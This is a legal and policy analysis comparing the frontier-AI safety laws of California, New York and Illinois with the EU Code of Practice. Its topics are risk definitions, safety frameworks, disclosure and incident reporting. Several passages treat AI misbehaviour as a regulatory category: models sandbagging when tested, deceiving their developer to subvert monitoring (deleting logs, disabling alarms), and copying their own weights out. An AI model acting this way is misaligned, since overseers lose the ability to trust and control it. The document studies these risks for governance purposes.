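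A developer would still be unwise to ignore the case in the states. Before release, nobody can predict whether an attack will cost $300 million or $3 billion, and a model that can black out one city may well be able to black out several. If the larger blackout is foreseeable, the developer has a catastrophic risk to address, provided enough of the loss counts as property loss.

**Mass manipulation of voters.** A political organisation uses a model to hold millions of personalised conversations, many of them deceptive, and changes the result of a national election. This is not a catastrophic risk under state law, because nobody is injured, no property is lost and none of the routes in the definition fits. The definition excludes political harm, however severe. In the EU, this is close to a textbook case of harmful manipulation. The Code refers specifically to personalised targeting, people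 who cannot reasonably detect the influence, and the undermining of democratic processes.

One practical reason for the American omission is that a state law requiring companies to assess how their products affect voters' opinions would probably be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects political speech. Such effects are also hard to measure, because an experiment can show that a model changes people's answers without showing that it would change an election result.

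If ten unconnected groups used the same model's expert help over a year to make poisons, and each killed ten people, the 100 deaths would far exceed the state minimum, but no single attack would come near it. The statutes do not define "incident" on its own, but the incident has to involve the model doing one of the listed things. This suggests that each act of assistance, together with the attack that followed, is a separate incident. A regulator could argue that the model's release was the incident and the attacks were its consequences, but that reading fits the wording badly.

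The state definition could still apply indirectly. If a model can help ten groups kill ten people each, there may be a foreseeable risk that it will help another group kill 51. The risk depends on the weapon, since some poisons are much harder to use on a crowd than on a family. The Code requires the company to assess the danger whether or not the state definition applies, and a harm that many users can repeat is a good example of one that spreads at scale.

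### Is the narrow definition better?

The best argument for the states' definition is that it makes the duties clear. A company faces penalties for breaking its own framework or making false statements about catastrophic risk, so it should know what the term means. A state lawyer can also prove a breach more easily when the law gives a figure and a list. With a broad definition, companies might spend their time documenting dozens of minor risks, and safety staff who have to write about non-human welfare would have less time to test for biological weapons risks.

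Supporters can also say that other laws already deal with many smaller harms. SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place, so those laws still apply to fraud, discrimination and defective products that fall outside catastrophic risk. Extreme harms need special treatment because a company that causes one may be unable to pay for the damage, and because compensation does little for people who have been killed.

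The definition is less clear than its figures make it seem. No test can show that a model will contribute to 51 casualties rather than 49, and much depends on undefined phrases such as "expert-level assistance" and "meaningful human oversight". The figures mainly show the scale of disaster the legislature had in mind. The definition is clearest about which subjects it excludes, so a developer in California can be confident that its framework need not discuss election manipulation or privacy.

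Critics of the narrow definition can point to the last three invented cases. Harm to a city's power supply, to an election or to 100 people in separate attacks is serious, and laws that punish the attackers afterwards do not make the developer look for the danger beforehand. The EU approach does require that, at least from signatories, but its wider coverage leaves companies less certain about what they have to assess.

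The single-incident rule and the oversight condition for cyberattacks seem the hardest parts of the state definition to defend. A legislature could total the deaths from repeated misuse of the same capability over a year, and include cyberattacks that people direct, without adopting the EU's whole list of social harms. These changes would keep a numerical minimum while covering the kind of misuse that a widely available model makes most likely, in which many people each do limited damage.

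## What must a safety framework contain, and how much did the states take from the EU Code?

The EU Code's Safety and Security chapter covers all ten topics that SB 53 requires in a safety framework. SB 53 requires a company to describe its own approach to each topic and follow it, whereas the Code specifies the steps signatories should take but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The ten topics

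The topics below come from the enacted text of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it. The right-hand column lists the closest provisions of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

| Topic | What an SB 53 framework must describe | Counterpart in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | How the company incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices | The framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice |
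| Risk thresholds | How it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk; multiple tiers are optional | Measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks, at least one of them not yet reached, and forecasts of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far |
| Mitigations | How it applies mitigations based on its assessments | Safeguards for each tier, robust enough to withstand deliberate attacks |
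| Deployment decisions | How it reviews assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company | No further development, release or use unless the company finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin |
| Third-party assessment | How it uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions |
| Weight security | How it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer | A security goal that specifies the expected attackers, and a list of measures to meet it |
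| Incident response | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Processes for tracking, investigating and reporting serious incidents |
| Internal governance | How it makes sure that these processes are carried out | Defined responsibilities from the board down to operational teams, with adequate resources |
| Internal use | How it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including a model circumventing oversight | No separate heading; the steps above also apply to the company's own use, and security measures treat the model as a possible insider threat |
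| Updates | What triggers an update, and when a modified model needs new disclosures | A process for updates, and a regular assessment of whether the framework is adequate and the company follows it |

The Code is much more detailed than California's law on securing model weights. A California framework must describe whatever cybersecurity practices the company has. A signatory to the Code must first decide which attackers it intends to keep out, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The signatory then needs a registry of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff with access, and isolated environments that stop a model from copying itself out. It can replace a listed measure with another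 that achieves the same objective. A model is exempt from these security duties if anyone can already download a more capable one.

The Code is also more specific about management. It presumes that a company has met its governance duty if a board committee oversees risk, the executives who run research and products manage it, and a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them. Someone must also assure the board that the system works, with support from internal auditors. A company can choose a different structure but loses the presumption. California only requires a company to describe the structure it has.

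### Describing an approach or following prescribed steps

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. On that reading, a company that never uses outside assessors could probably meet the third-party requirement by stating that it doesn't.

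The Code requires a signatory to identify and analyse systemic risks, then decide whether each one is acceptable. If one is not, the company must add safeguards and start again. It must complete this process before it puts a model on the market, and run lighter tests at set points during development.

Suppose a company defines three tiers of biological weapons risk, and a model reaches the second if it doubles the rate at which novices complete a set of laboratory planning tasks. In testing, the model multiplies that rate by 1.7. That is below the second tier, but the Code requires a safety margin that allows for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model and the failure of safeguards. If, with that margin, any factor above 1.5 counts as reaching the tier, the company must apply the second-tier safeguards and reassess the model. It can release the model only after concluding that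 the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Code also sets standards for the tests. Evaluators have to draw out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming when it detects a test. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since a refusal can hide a model's capabilities. The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Methods must be reproducible, and results must reasonably indicate how the model behaves outside testing.

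A company could adopt the same procedure in its California framework, and SB 53 would then require the company to follow it. But the company could instead write that senior staff consider test results alongside other relevant factors before a release. That sentence also describes an approach to deployment decisions, but it would be very hard to violate.

SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a loose promise leaves the Attorney General with nothing to prove in court. Companies may still write precise ones to look careful to the customers, journalists and rivals who will read them, but the statute sets no minimum level of detail to counter the legal incentive.

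The Code also has a weakness, because the company chooses the tiers, the size of the safety margin and the level of risk it will accept. In the example, it could have put the second tier at a fivefold improvement and released the model without further safeguards. It would have to justify that choice to the AI Office, which receives the framework without redactions, but the Code sets no numerical limit that the choice would have broken. Many of the Code's requirements also depend on the word "appropriate". A regulator might find it easier to prove that a company broke a specific promise in a California framework than that it chose an inappropriate safety margin under the Code.

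Even so, the Code seems stronger than SB 53 on this point. A signatory must decide whether the risk is acceptable and hold back the model if it isn't. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the company could still release the model after alarming assessments if its framework allowed that.

### Updates

Both texts require a regular review. In California, a company must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not prevent a company from weakening its framework. It could loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 5 March and publish the change on 31 March. But it could not claim on 5 March to be following the old version still on its website, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading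 statements about compliance.

Under the Code, a signatory assesses its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework no longer works or that staff aren't following it. Such reasons could include a serious incident, a near miss or a change in how the company develops its models. The assessment has to list any breaches of the framework since the previous assessment and explain why they happened. SB 53 has no equivalent duty to look for breaches.

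Under the Code, a company must give each update a version number and a changelog explaining what changed and why, and must give the AI Office access within five business days. Weakening a framework is harder to defend in the EU, because the updated version must still be at least state of the art. A new company must approve its first framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

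### Model reports

In the states, the basic transparency report mostly describes the product. It gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer also summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, a document that many companies already publish with a new model.

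The EU Code's Safety and Security Model Report is closer to a technical file. It goes to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. It must include:

- a description of the model, how the company developed it and how the company intends it to behave;
- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail;
- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how each test was run and scored;
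- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards, with their limitations;
- any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The samples matter because a score alone can mislead. A model might do badly on a test of chemical weapons knowledge because it doesn't know the chemistry, because it refused the questions, or because the testing software had a fault, and a reader can't tell which from the score. Five samples won't always settle the question, but the AI Office can request more. A California transparency report could summarise the same test in one sentence.

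A company must update its report if one of the conditions for failure is met. For example, it might justify releasing a model because the model can't yet carry out a cyberattack without help. That justification no longer holds if customers then connect the model to new tools that let it carry one out alone.

Signatories to the EU Code must update a Model Report whenever they have reason to think that its main justification has been materially undermined, for example by a near miss or better test methods. They must also send an update at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, such as a model whose capabilities and behaviour haven't changed. The states require a new transparency report only when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model, so a company can leave its report unchanged if outside researchers discover a dangerous ability in a model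 a year after its release.

The Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail. It also lets a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version on time. A model that is no more capable or dangerous than one the company has already assessed is exempt from some requirements, including the six-monthly updates.

### New York and Illinois

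New York's amended RAISE Act copies this part of SB 53. Morrison Foerster lists the same ten topics and concludes that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The annual review and the 30-day rule are also the same. A company with a valid California framework should therefore need no new content for New York, at least until the DFS office uses its power to add reporting or publication requirements.

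Illinois stays close to the same template. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same annual review and 30-day deadline, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists transparency report items that match California's. In a small departure, Illinois requires the summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Researchers could then compare reports from many companies without copying the information by hand.

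Illinois's annual audit may have a larger effect on what companies write. To judge whether a company followed its framework, an auditor needs commitments specific enough to check, and may object to a vague promise to consider all relevant factors. If auditors do object, frameworks could become more precise in all three states, since a company is unlikely to publish a separate one for Illinois.

### Did the states borrow from the EU?

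SB 53 and the Code may be similar because California borrowed from Europe or because both drew on the same earlier documents. The dates are consistent with either explanation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Leading developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit |
| November and December 2024 | First and second drafts of the EU Code |
| March 2025 | Third draft of the EU Code; draft of the California Report |
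| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the original RAISE Act; the final California Report appears on 17 June |
| 9 July 2025 | Senator Wiener announces the expanded SB 53 |
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the final Code |
| 5 September 2025 | Further amendments give SB 53 its final form |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Governor Hochul signs the original RAISE Act |
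| 6 January 2026 | New York lawmakers introduce the replacement text |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the replacement |

The dates of the Code's drafts come from GPAI Safeguards, an anonymous website, so they are less reliable than the rest. If these dates are right, California's lawmakers could have read three drafts before July 2025 and had the final Code for eight weeks before the September amendments.

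The documents that explain SB 53 credit sources other than the EU Code. Senator Scott Wiener's press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, says that the new provisions draw on the California Report and "codify voluntary agreements made by leading AI developers", with a link to the Seoul commitments. The findings at the start of SB 53 also cite the California Report and describe companies' existing frameworks as an industry best practice, but they don't mention the EU.

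In Seoul, the companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds for risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the frameworks that followed typically cover risk assessment, capability thresholds, mitigations, pause commitments and governance. Most of SB 53's ten topics were therefore familiar to the industry before either the Code or the California Report was final.

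Overlap between SB 53 and the Code is evidence of borrowing only if the companies' documents didn't already contain the same thing. SB 53 lacks several of the Code's distinctive features, including the safety margin, the forecasts of when a model will reach the next tier, and the requirement to justify each release to a regulator. It also makes multiple tiers optional and leaves out the duty to hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable, although the companies had promised something similar in Seoul.

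The provisions on internal use are perhaps the most likely to have been borrowed from the EU Code. Both texts extend risk management to models that a company uses internally, and both address models that evade oversight. But the wording differs, and worries about losing control of models were already common. The California Report referred to growing evidence of such concerns.

California's late amendments also moved SB 53 further from the Code. The September version dropped the planned independent audits, simplified the disclosures and renamed "safety and security protocols" as frontier AI frameworks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the bill was narrowed in response to opponents' concerns. The changes suggest that lawmakers were not trying to match the Code.

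European ideas may still have reached California indirectly. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the Code's working groups and also led the *International AI Safety Report*. The committee's analysis of SB 53 uses the report's January 2025 edition to explain the risks. People who write about frontier safety know one another's work, so a search for matching phrases would not find every influence. CSET suggested in July 2025 that the Code might shape expectations for frontier AI governance worldwide, and this may yet happen through company practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53 and common company policies. A developer that followed it would voluntarily bring much of the Code's procedure into its American framework.

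It is much easier to show that the states borrowed from each other. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that Hochul and legislative leaders used the California law as the framework for New York's. The statutes' matching wording confirms this. The safest conclusion is that New York and Illinois copied California, while California and the EU separately adapted what the leading companies were already doing.

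### How demanding were the companies' own frameworks?

California built its law on company frameworks, so their quality matters. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and their colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, assessed 12 of these frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. They adapted the criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they gave a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

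One of their main tests is whether a framework links risks to safeguards in advance. A company should state how much risk it will tolerate, choose a measurable sign that a model has become more dangerous, and specify how effective its safeguards must be once that sign appears. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company should pause.

The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best existing practices would have earned 75%.

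A score of 18% doesn't mean that a company does only 18% of what it should. The researchers scored written commitments, which may be better or worse than what a company actually does, and they checked whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. Scoring also involved judgement. The criteria follow a risk management framework by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos co-wrote the study, so SaferAI was partly measuring companies against its own idea of good practice. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

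Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Many used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a position similar to an executive risk officer.

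The Code addresses most of these gaps, at least on paper. Signatories must carry out open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, define measurable risk tiers, and stop if they find the risks unacceptable. Its model governance structure includes a risk executive and internal auditors. The Code is weaker on risk tolerance, because it lets companies express their estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which is close to the practice the study criticises.

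SB 53 would leave most of the gaps open. A framework can cover all ten topics in the discretionary language that earned companies low scores, and the statute doesn't require companies to search for unknown risks or appoint a risk officer. The law does address one criticism in the study, that some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish their reasons for any material change to their frameworks.

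## What must be published, and what goes only to regulators?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their main safety documents. A company can redact parts of its published framework, and state officials won't routinely see those parts. The EU's AI Office receives almost unredacted documents, but the public sees much less than in California, so outsiders have to rely on the office's staff to review them well.

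### The documents and their readers

| Document | Required by | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | California, New York | The public, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | California, New York | The public, apart from redactions |
| Summaries of risk assessments on internal use | California, New York | OES in California, the DFS office in New York |
| Disclosure statement on ownership | New York | The DFS office, which publishes a list of the companies that have filed |
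| Safety framework | EU Code | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary |
| Model Report | EU Code | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary |
| Details of architecture, evaluations and safeguards | EU Code | The AI Office, on request |
| Technical documentation | AI Act, Article 53 | The AI Office and businesses that build on the model |
| Summary of training content | AI Act, Article 53 | The public |

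Illinois divides its documents much as New York does. Incident reports are confidential in California and New York.

According to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), providers must publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the AI Office. This summary matters a great deal to copyright holders but is little help in judging whether the model is dangerous.

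METR's example framework, written for a hypothetical developer, has sections on what the company's model reports contain and when it updates them. California would require a large developer that adopted the framework to publish those sections. The reports themselves, including the test results, would go to the EU's AI Office.

### Internal use

In California, a large developer must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of a model, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer can choose that other schedule and only has to tell OES in writing, according to the enacted text that AGORA reproduces. In New York, the DFS office must agree to any alternative, under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A company that wanted to file once a year would therefore need permission in New York, while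 in California an objector would have to show that the schedule was unreasonable.

Neither law specifies what the summary must contain. A company that hasn't assessed internal use has no summary to send. But it would risk breaking the law if it stopped making these assessments, because its framework must describe how it makes them and the law requires it to follow the framework.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public, but late amendments removed them from the public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. This was a large concession, since a company's most capable model may be one it hasn't released. Outsiders can read about the company's general method in its framework but learn nothing about the results. The secrecy has a reasonable justification, because an assessment might describe an unreleased product or explain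 how a model got around its monitoring.

### Ownership in New York

New York requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with the DFS office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The law firm Davis Polk notes that SB 53 has no equivalent. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, contacts and owners. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information materially changes.

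How much ownership information a company gives depends on whether it or its ultimate parent is privately held or publicly traded. A private company lists everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who held such a stake in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, so a laboratory that belongs to a listed technology company might name only its parent.

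The statement gives the regulator a contact person and a record of who controls the company, which could be useful after a takeover. It contains no information about how dangerous a model is.

### What the AI Office receives

Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must give the AI Office their frameworks and Model Reports without redactions, except for passages in a Model Report that national security law requires them to remove. They must provide the report by the time the model goes on the market, through either a secure channel or a public link. They may publish the whole report, though few would want to.

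Part of the report covers changes that could affect the risks from AI more widely. The Code's examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models, more efficient architectures, and better techniques for training a model across scattered computers. Another is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read, which weakens one way of monitoring it. Some of this information would be valuable to competitors. The AI Office receives it from several companies, so it may notice a trend that no single company can see.

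The AI Office can also ask for a detailed description of a model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, how the company tested it and what safeguards it has. Signatories must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. They must also track their key decisions on systemic risk, but need only gather those records when the AI Office requests them.

The public sees much less. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that models qualifying as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt.

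Whether a company must publish a summary depends on how "necessary" is interpreted. Outside researchers could argue that they can't look for dangers the company missed without knowing what it tested, which would make publication necessary for almost every new frontier model. A company could answer that the AI Office already has the full report and that a public summary adds nothing to safety. The company decides first, so its view will prevail unless the AI Office objects.

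### Redactions

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The published version must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason permits. The developer must keep the redacted text for five years. New York has the same rules.

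A company could, for example, remove the names of the pathogens it used in a test, but it would have to give a reason, such as that the list would help an attacker choose one. Redacting a capability threshold as a trade secret would be harder to defend, since many companies already publish theirs.

SB 53 doesn't require the company to send the unredacted version to OES. The Attorney General would probably discover an unjustified redaction only by investigating, though the five-year rule at least ensures that the unredacted text still exists. New York could close this gap without a new law, because the DFS office may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks.

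The Code allows companies to remove material from the EU's public summaries if publishing it would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Its clause on removals doesn't require them to mark or explain what they took out, whereas a reader in California can at least see that something is missing.

### Confidential files and public-records law

California and New York exempt incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments from their public-records laws, because government documents are often open to anyone who asks. California also exempts reports from employees. Its constitution protects public access to official documents, so the legislature had to justify the restriction. It found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

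New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to internal-use assessments under section 1421 of the Act, but the duty to file summaries of them is in section 1422. California's exemption refers to the same section that contains the duty, so New York's drafters probably copied the exemption but moved the duty. The discrepancy is unlikely to lead a court to release the summaries.

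The exemption also doesn't mention ownership disclosure statements. The Act keeps contact details off the published list of filers, but a journalist could request the rest of a statement under New York's Freedom of Information Law. The company would then have to rely on that law's general exceptions to keep it private.

Other officials may still see a confidential file. California's OES must limit access to internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 expressly lets state officials pass incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that clause does not cover internal-use summaries. New York's DFS office can send internal-use summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

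The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It protects trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, except in cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. *Recital 167* adds that confidentiality should protect public and national security and the integrity of legal proceedings.

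A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies. Regulators must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary", a term the Act doesn't define, while a company can often block access just by claiming that information is confidential. The criticism matters less for the frameworks and Model Reports of companies that signed the Code, because they have already promised to hand those over. It matters more for providers that haven't signed, and for outsiders who want to know what the AI Office has learned.

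### False statements

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. New York copied both rules, and in both states only large developers face penalties.

As worded, the prohibition covers interviews, blog posts and remarks to investors as well as the documents the law requires. If a chief executive told a conference that a model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, when the company's tests had shown that it could, the statement would probably break the law.

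A statement is exempt if the speaker made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that relied on careful tests which later proved faulty should be exempt, but an executive who sincerely repeated a claim without checking it might not be.

Detecting a false public statement usually requires comparing it with the company's private records. In New York, the Attorney General may receive an internal-use summary from the DFS office and compare it with what the company has told the public. SB 53 does not expressly provide for sending such summaries to California's Attorney General, who may have to rely on an employee coming forward.

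The rule against misleading claims may also discourage companies from volunteering information, because any extra claim they publish could be found misleading. A cautious lawyer will advise a company to publish the required summaries and little else. SB 53 encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but doesn't require them.

### Annual reports from the states

Official reports will give the public some information about confidential files. From 1 January 2027, OES must report every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and California's Attorney General must do the same for employee reports. Both annual reports go to the Legislature and the Governor and contain only anonymised and aggregated information. New York's annual reports begin on 1 January 2028.

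It is difficult to keep developers anonymous when the law covers so few of them. If OES reviewed two incidents in a year, even a brief description might identify the developer, and a description vague enough to prevent this might be useless to researchers.

OES's report also doesn't have to cover internal-use assessments, so Californians may not learn, even in general terms, what those assessments found. New York's office can include in its report any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety, and must include any changes to the law that it recommends.

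### Publication or confidential filing?

In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature accepted that the major developers already published frameworks, but concluded that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. A legal duty prevents a company from stopping publication when it becomes inconvenient. *What is California's AI safety law*, from the think tank Brookings, describes the state's strategy as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. This strategy works only if the published documents contain evidence. A general promise to take biological risks seriously, for example, would give a future legislature almost nothing to use.

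Publication also lets outsiders scrutinize companies without the government paying them. SaferAI's researchers could score 12 companies' frameworks because the companies had published them, and a journalist or rival may notice a dropped commitment before any official does. Outsiders can't check a confidential Model Report, and they may not even know whether a company has filed anything with regulators. For example, OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

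But attackers can also read public documents, as can lawyers looking for a broken promise, which gives companies another reason to write vague frameworks. Confidential filing reduces this pressure. A company can tell the AI Office that a safeguard failed one test in five without also telling people who might exploit the weakness.

That admission is useful only if someone competent reads it. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* praised the AI Office's staff but wanted many more of them, including 100 in its AI safety unit. They worried that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. When drafting the chapter, they had assumed it would cover 5 to 15 providers. If ten providers each had two leading models and reported on both twice a year, the AI Office would receive 40 long technical reports annually,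 as well as the frameworks and incident reports.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. For public bodies to check companies' claims, as the report proposes, a framework must be specific enough for a reader to tell whether the company has broken it. Two of the report's writers now work on the company and government sides of this process, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Michael Chen at OES.

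New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's. New York requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while SB 53 requires only a description of the company's approach. Davis Polk reads both laws as requiring detail, but the words "in detail" don't appear in California's. The DFS office has rule-making power, so it may be the first American regulator to decide how much detail is enough.

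Publishing a capability threshold and the safeguards it triggers would give an attacker little help and let outsiders judge whether the company kept its word. Test questions and known weaknesses in safeguards are better kept confidential. California could obtain more of this confidential information by requiring companies to send OES the unredacted versions they already have to keep, although OES would then need people able to assess them.

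## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report the same short list of incidents, usually only after somebody has been harmed. Developers have 72 hours to report in New York and Illinois, and 15 days in California. A company that signed the EU Code must also report serious security breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was harmed.

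### Critical safety incidents in the states

The state laws call a reportable event a "critical safety incident." *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds, each with a condition that excludes many cases.

| Event | Condition |
|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | The event "results in death or bodily injury" |
| Harm | It comes from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" |
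| "Loss of control of a frontier model" | It causes "death or bodily injury" |
| A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | This happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the developer's systems. The same category covers an intruder who only looks at the weights, or who alters them to plant a hidden behaviour. These incidents are reportable in this category only if someone is hurt as a result, so if a thief posted a frontier model's weights on a public website, the developer would have nothing to report in it until an injury followed. One minor injury is enough, but property damage of any size doesn't count.

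Harm from a catastrophic risk is the only category that includes property damage. On the most natural reading, the harm itself must reach the minimum for catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). If a group killed ten people with a poison it had made on a model's expert advice, the developer would probably have no duty to report it. The death toll would be too low, and the incident would not involve stolen weights, a loss of control over the model, or the model deceiving its developer. The statute still leaves room for a regulator to argue that an attack which killed ten people but might have killed hundreds was a catastrophic risk that partly materialised.

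SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, but the term would presumably cover a model that copied itself to outside computers and ran for a week while its developer tried to stop it. The developer would still not have to report the escape as a loss of control unless it injured someone.

Deception of the developer is the only category that requires no harm. The deception must be aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring, so a model that lies to a customer doesn't qualify. Deception during a test counts unless the test was designed to provoke it. So a model that hid its actions from its monitors during a test of its hacking skills could qualify, which matters for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

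The deception must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If a model deleted a log entry to hide that it had skipped a tedious step in a programming task, most developers would see little sign of increased catastrophic risk. They should see one if it disabled an alarm so that it could copy its own weights. Many cases will fall between these two. The developer is the first to decide whether such a case meets the test, and outsiders will rarely know about the case.

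SB 53 as enacted covers fewer incidents than a California State Senate press release suggests. The release lists model-enabled weapons threats, major cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of reportable incidents. Under the enacted text, a threat alone is not reportable, and a cyberattack or loss of control usually has to cause harm first.

New York and Illinois adopted California's four categories of incident, with the same conditions. The categories appear in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), the part of the amended RAISE Act that defines its terms, and in the Illinois General Assembly's Act. The New York State Senate's press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, presents New York's reporting rules as stronger than California's. New York does set a shorter deadline and require companies to report with less certainty, but it doesn't require reports on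 any additional kind of incident.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must track, document and report "serious incidents". Article 3(49) defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" lead to certain harms. *How to report serious AI incidents*, a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure, lists these harms as death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The summary also includes incidents that "may cause" such harms, which is broader than the Act's wording.

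One death is enough for a serious incident under the EU rules, and the word "indirectly" seems to cover harm that a person inflicts with a model's help. The ten poisonings would therefore probably count as a serious incident in the EU, but the state laws would probably not require a report.

The definition fits general-purpose models awkwardly because it refers to AI systems, such as a finished chatbot or medical device, whereas Article 55 regulates the models inside them. Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain the definition in detail, but only for high-risk systems, whose providers report under Article 73. The guidelines expressly exclude incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, so a model developer can't use them to determine its reporting deadlines.

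The Code of Practice supplies most of the missing detail for companies that signed it. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, the Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights. Such breaches are not among the harms listed in Article 3(49), so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a theft of weights is not a serious incident until it leads to one of those harms.

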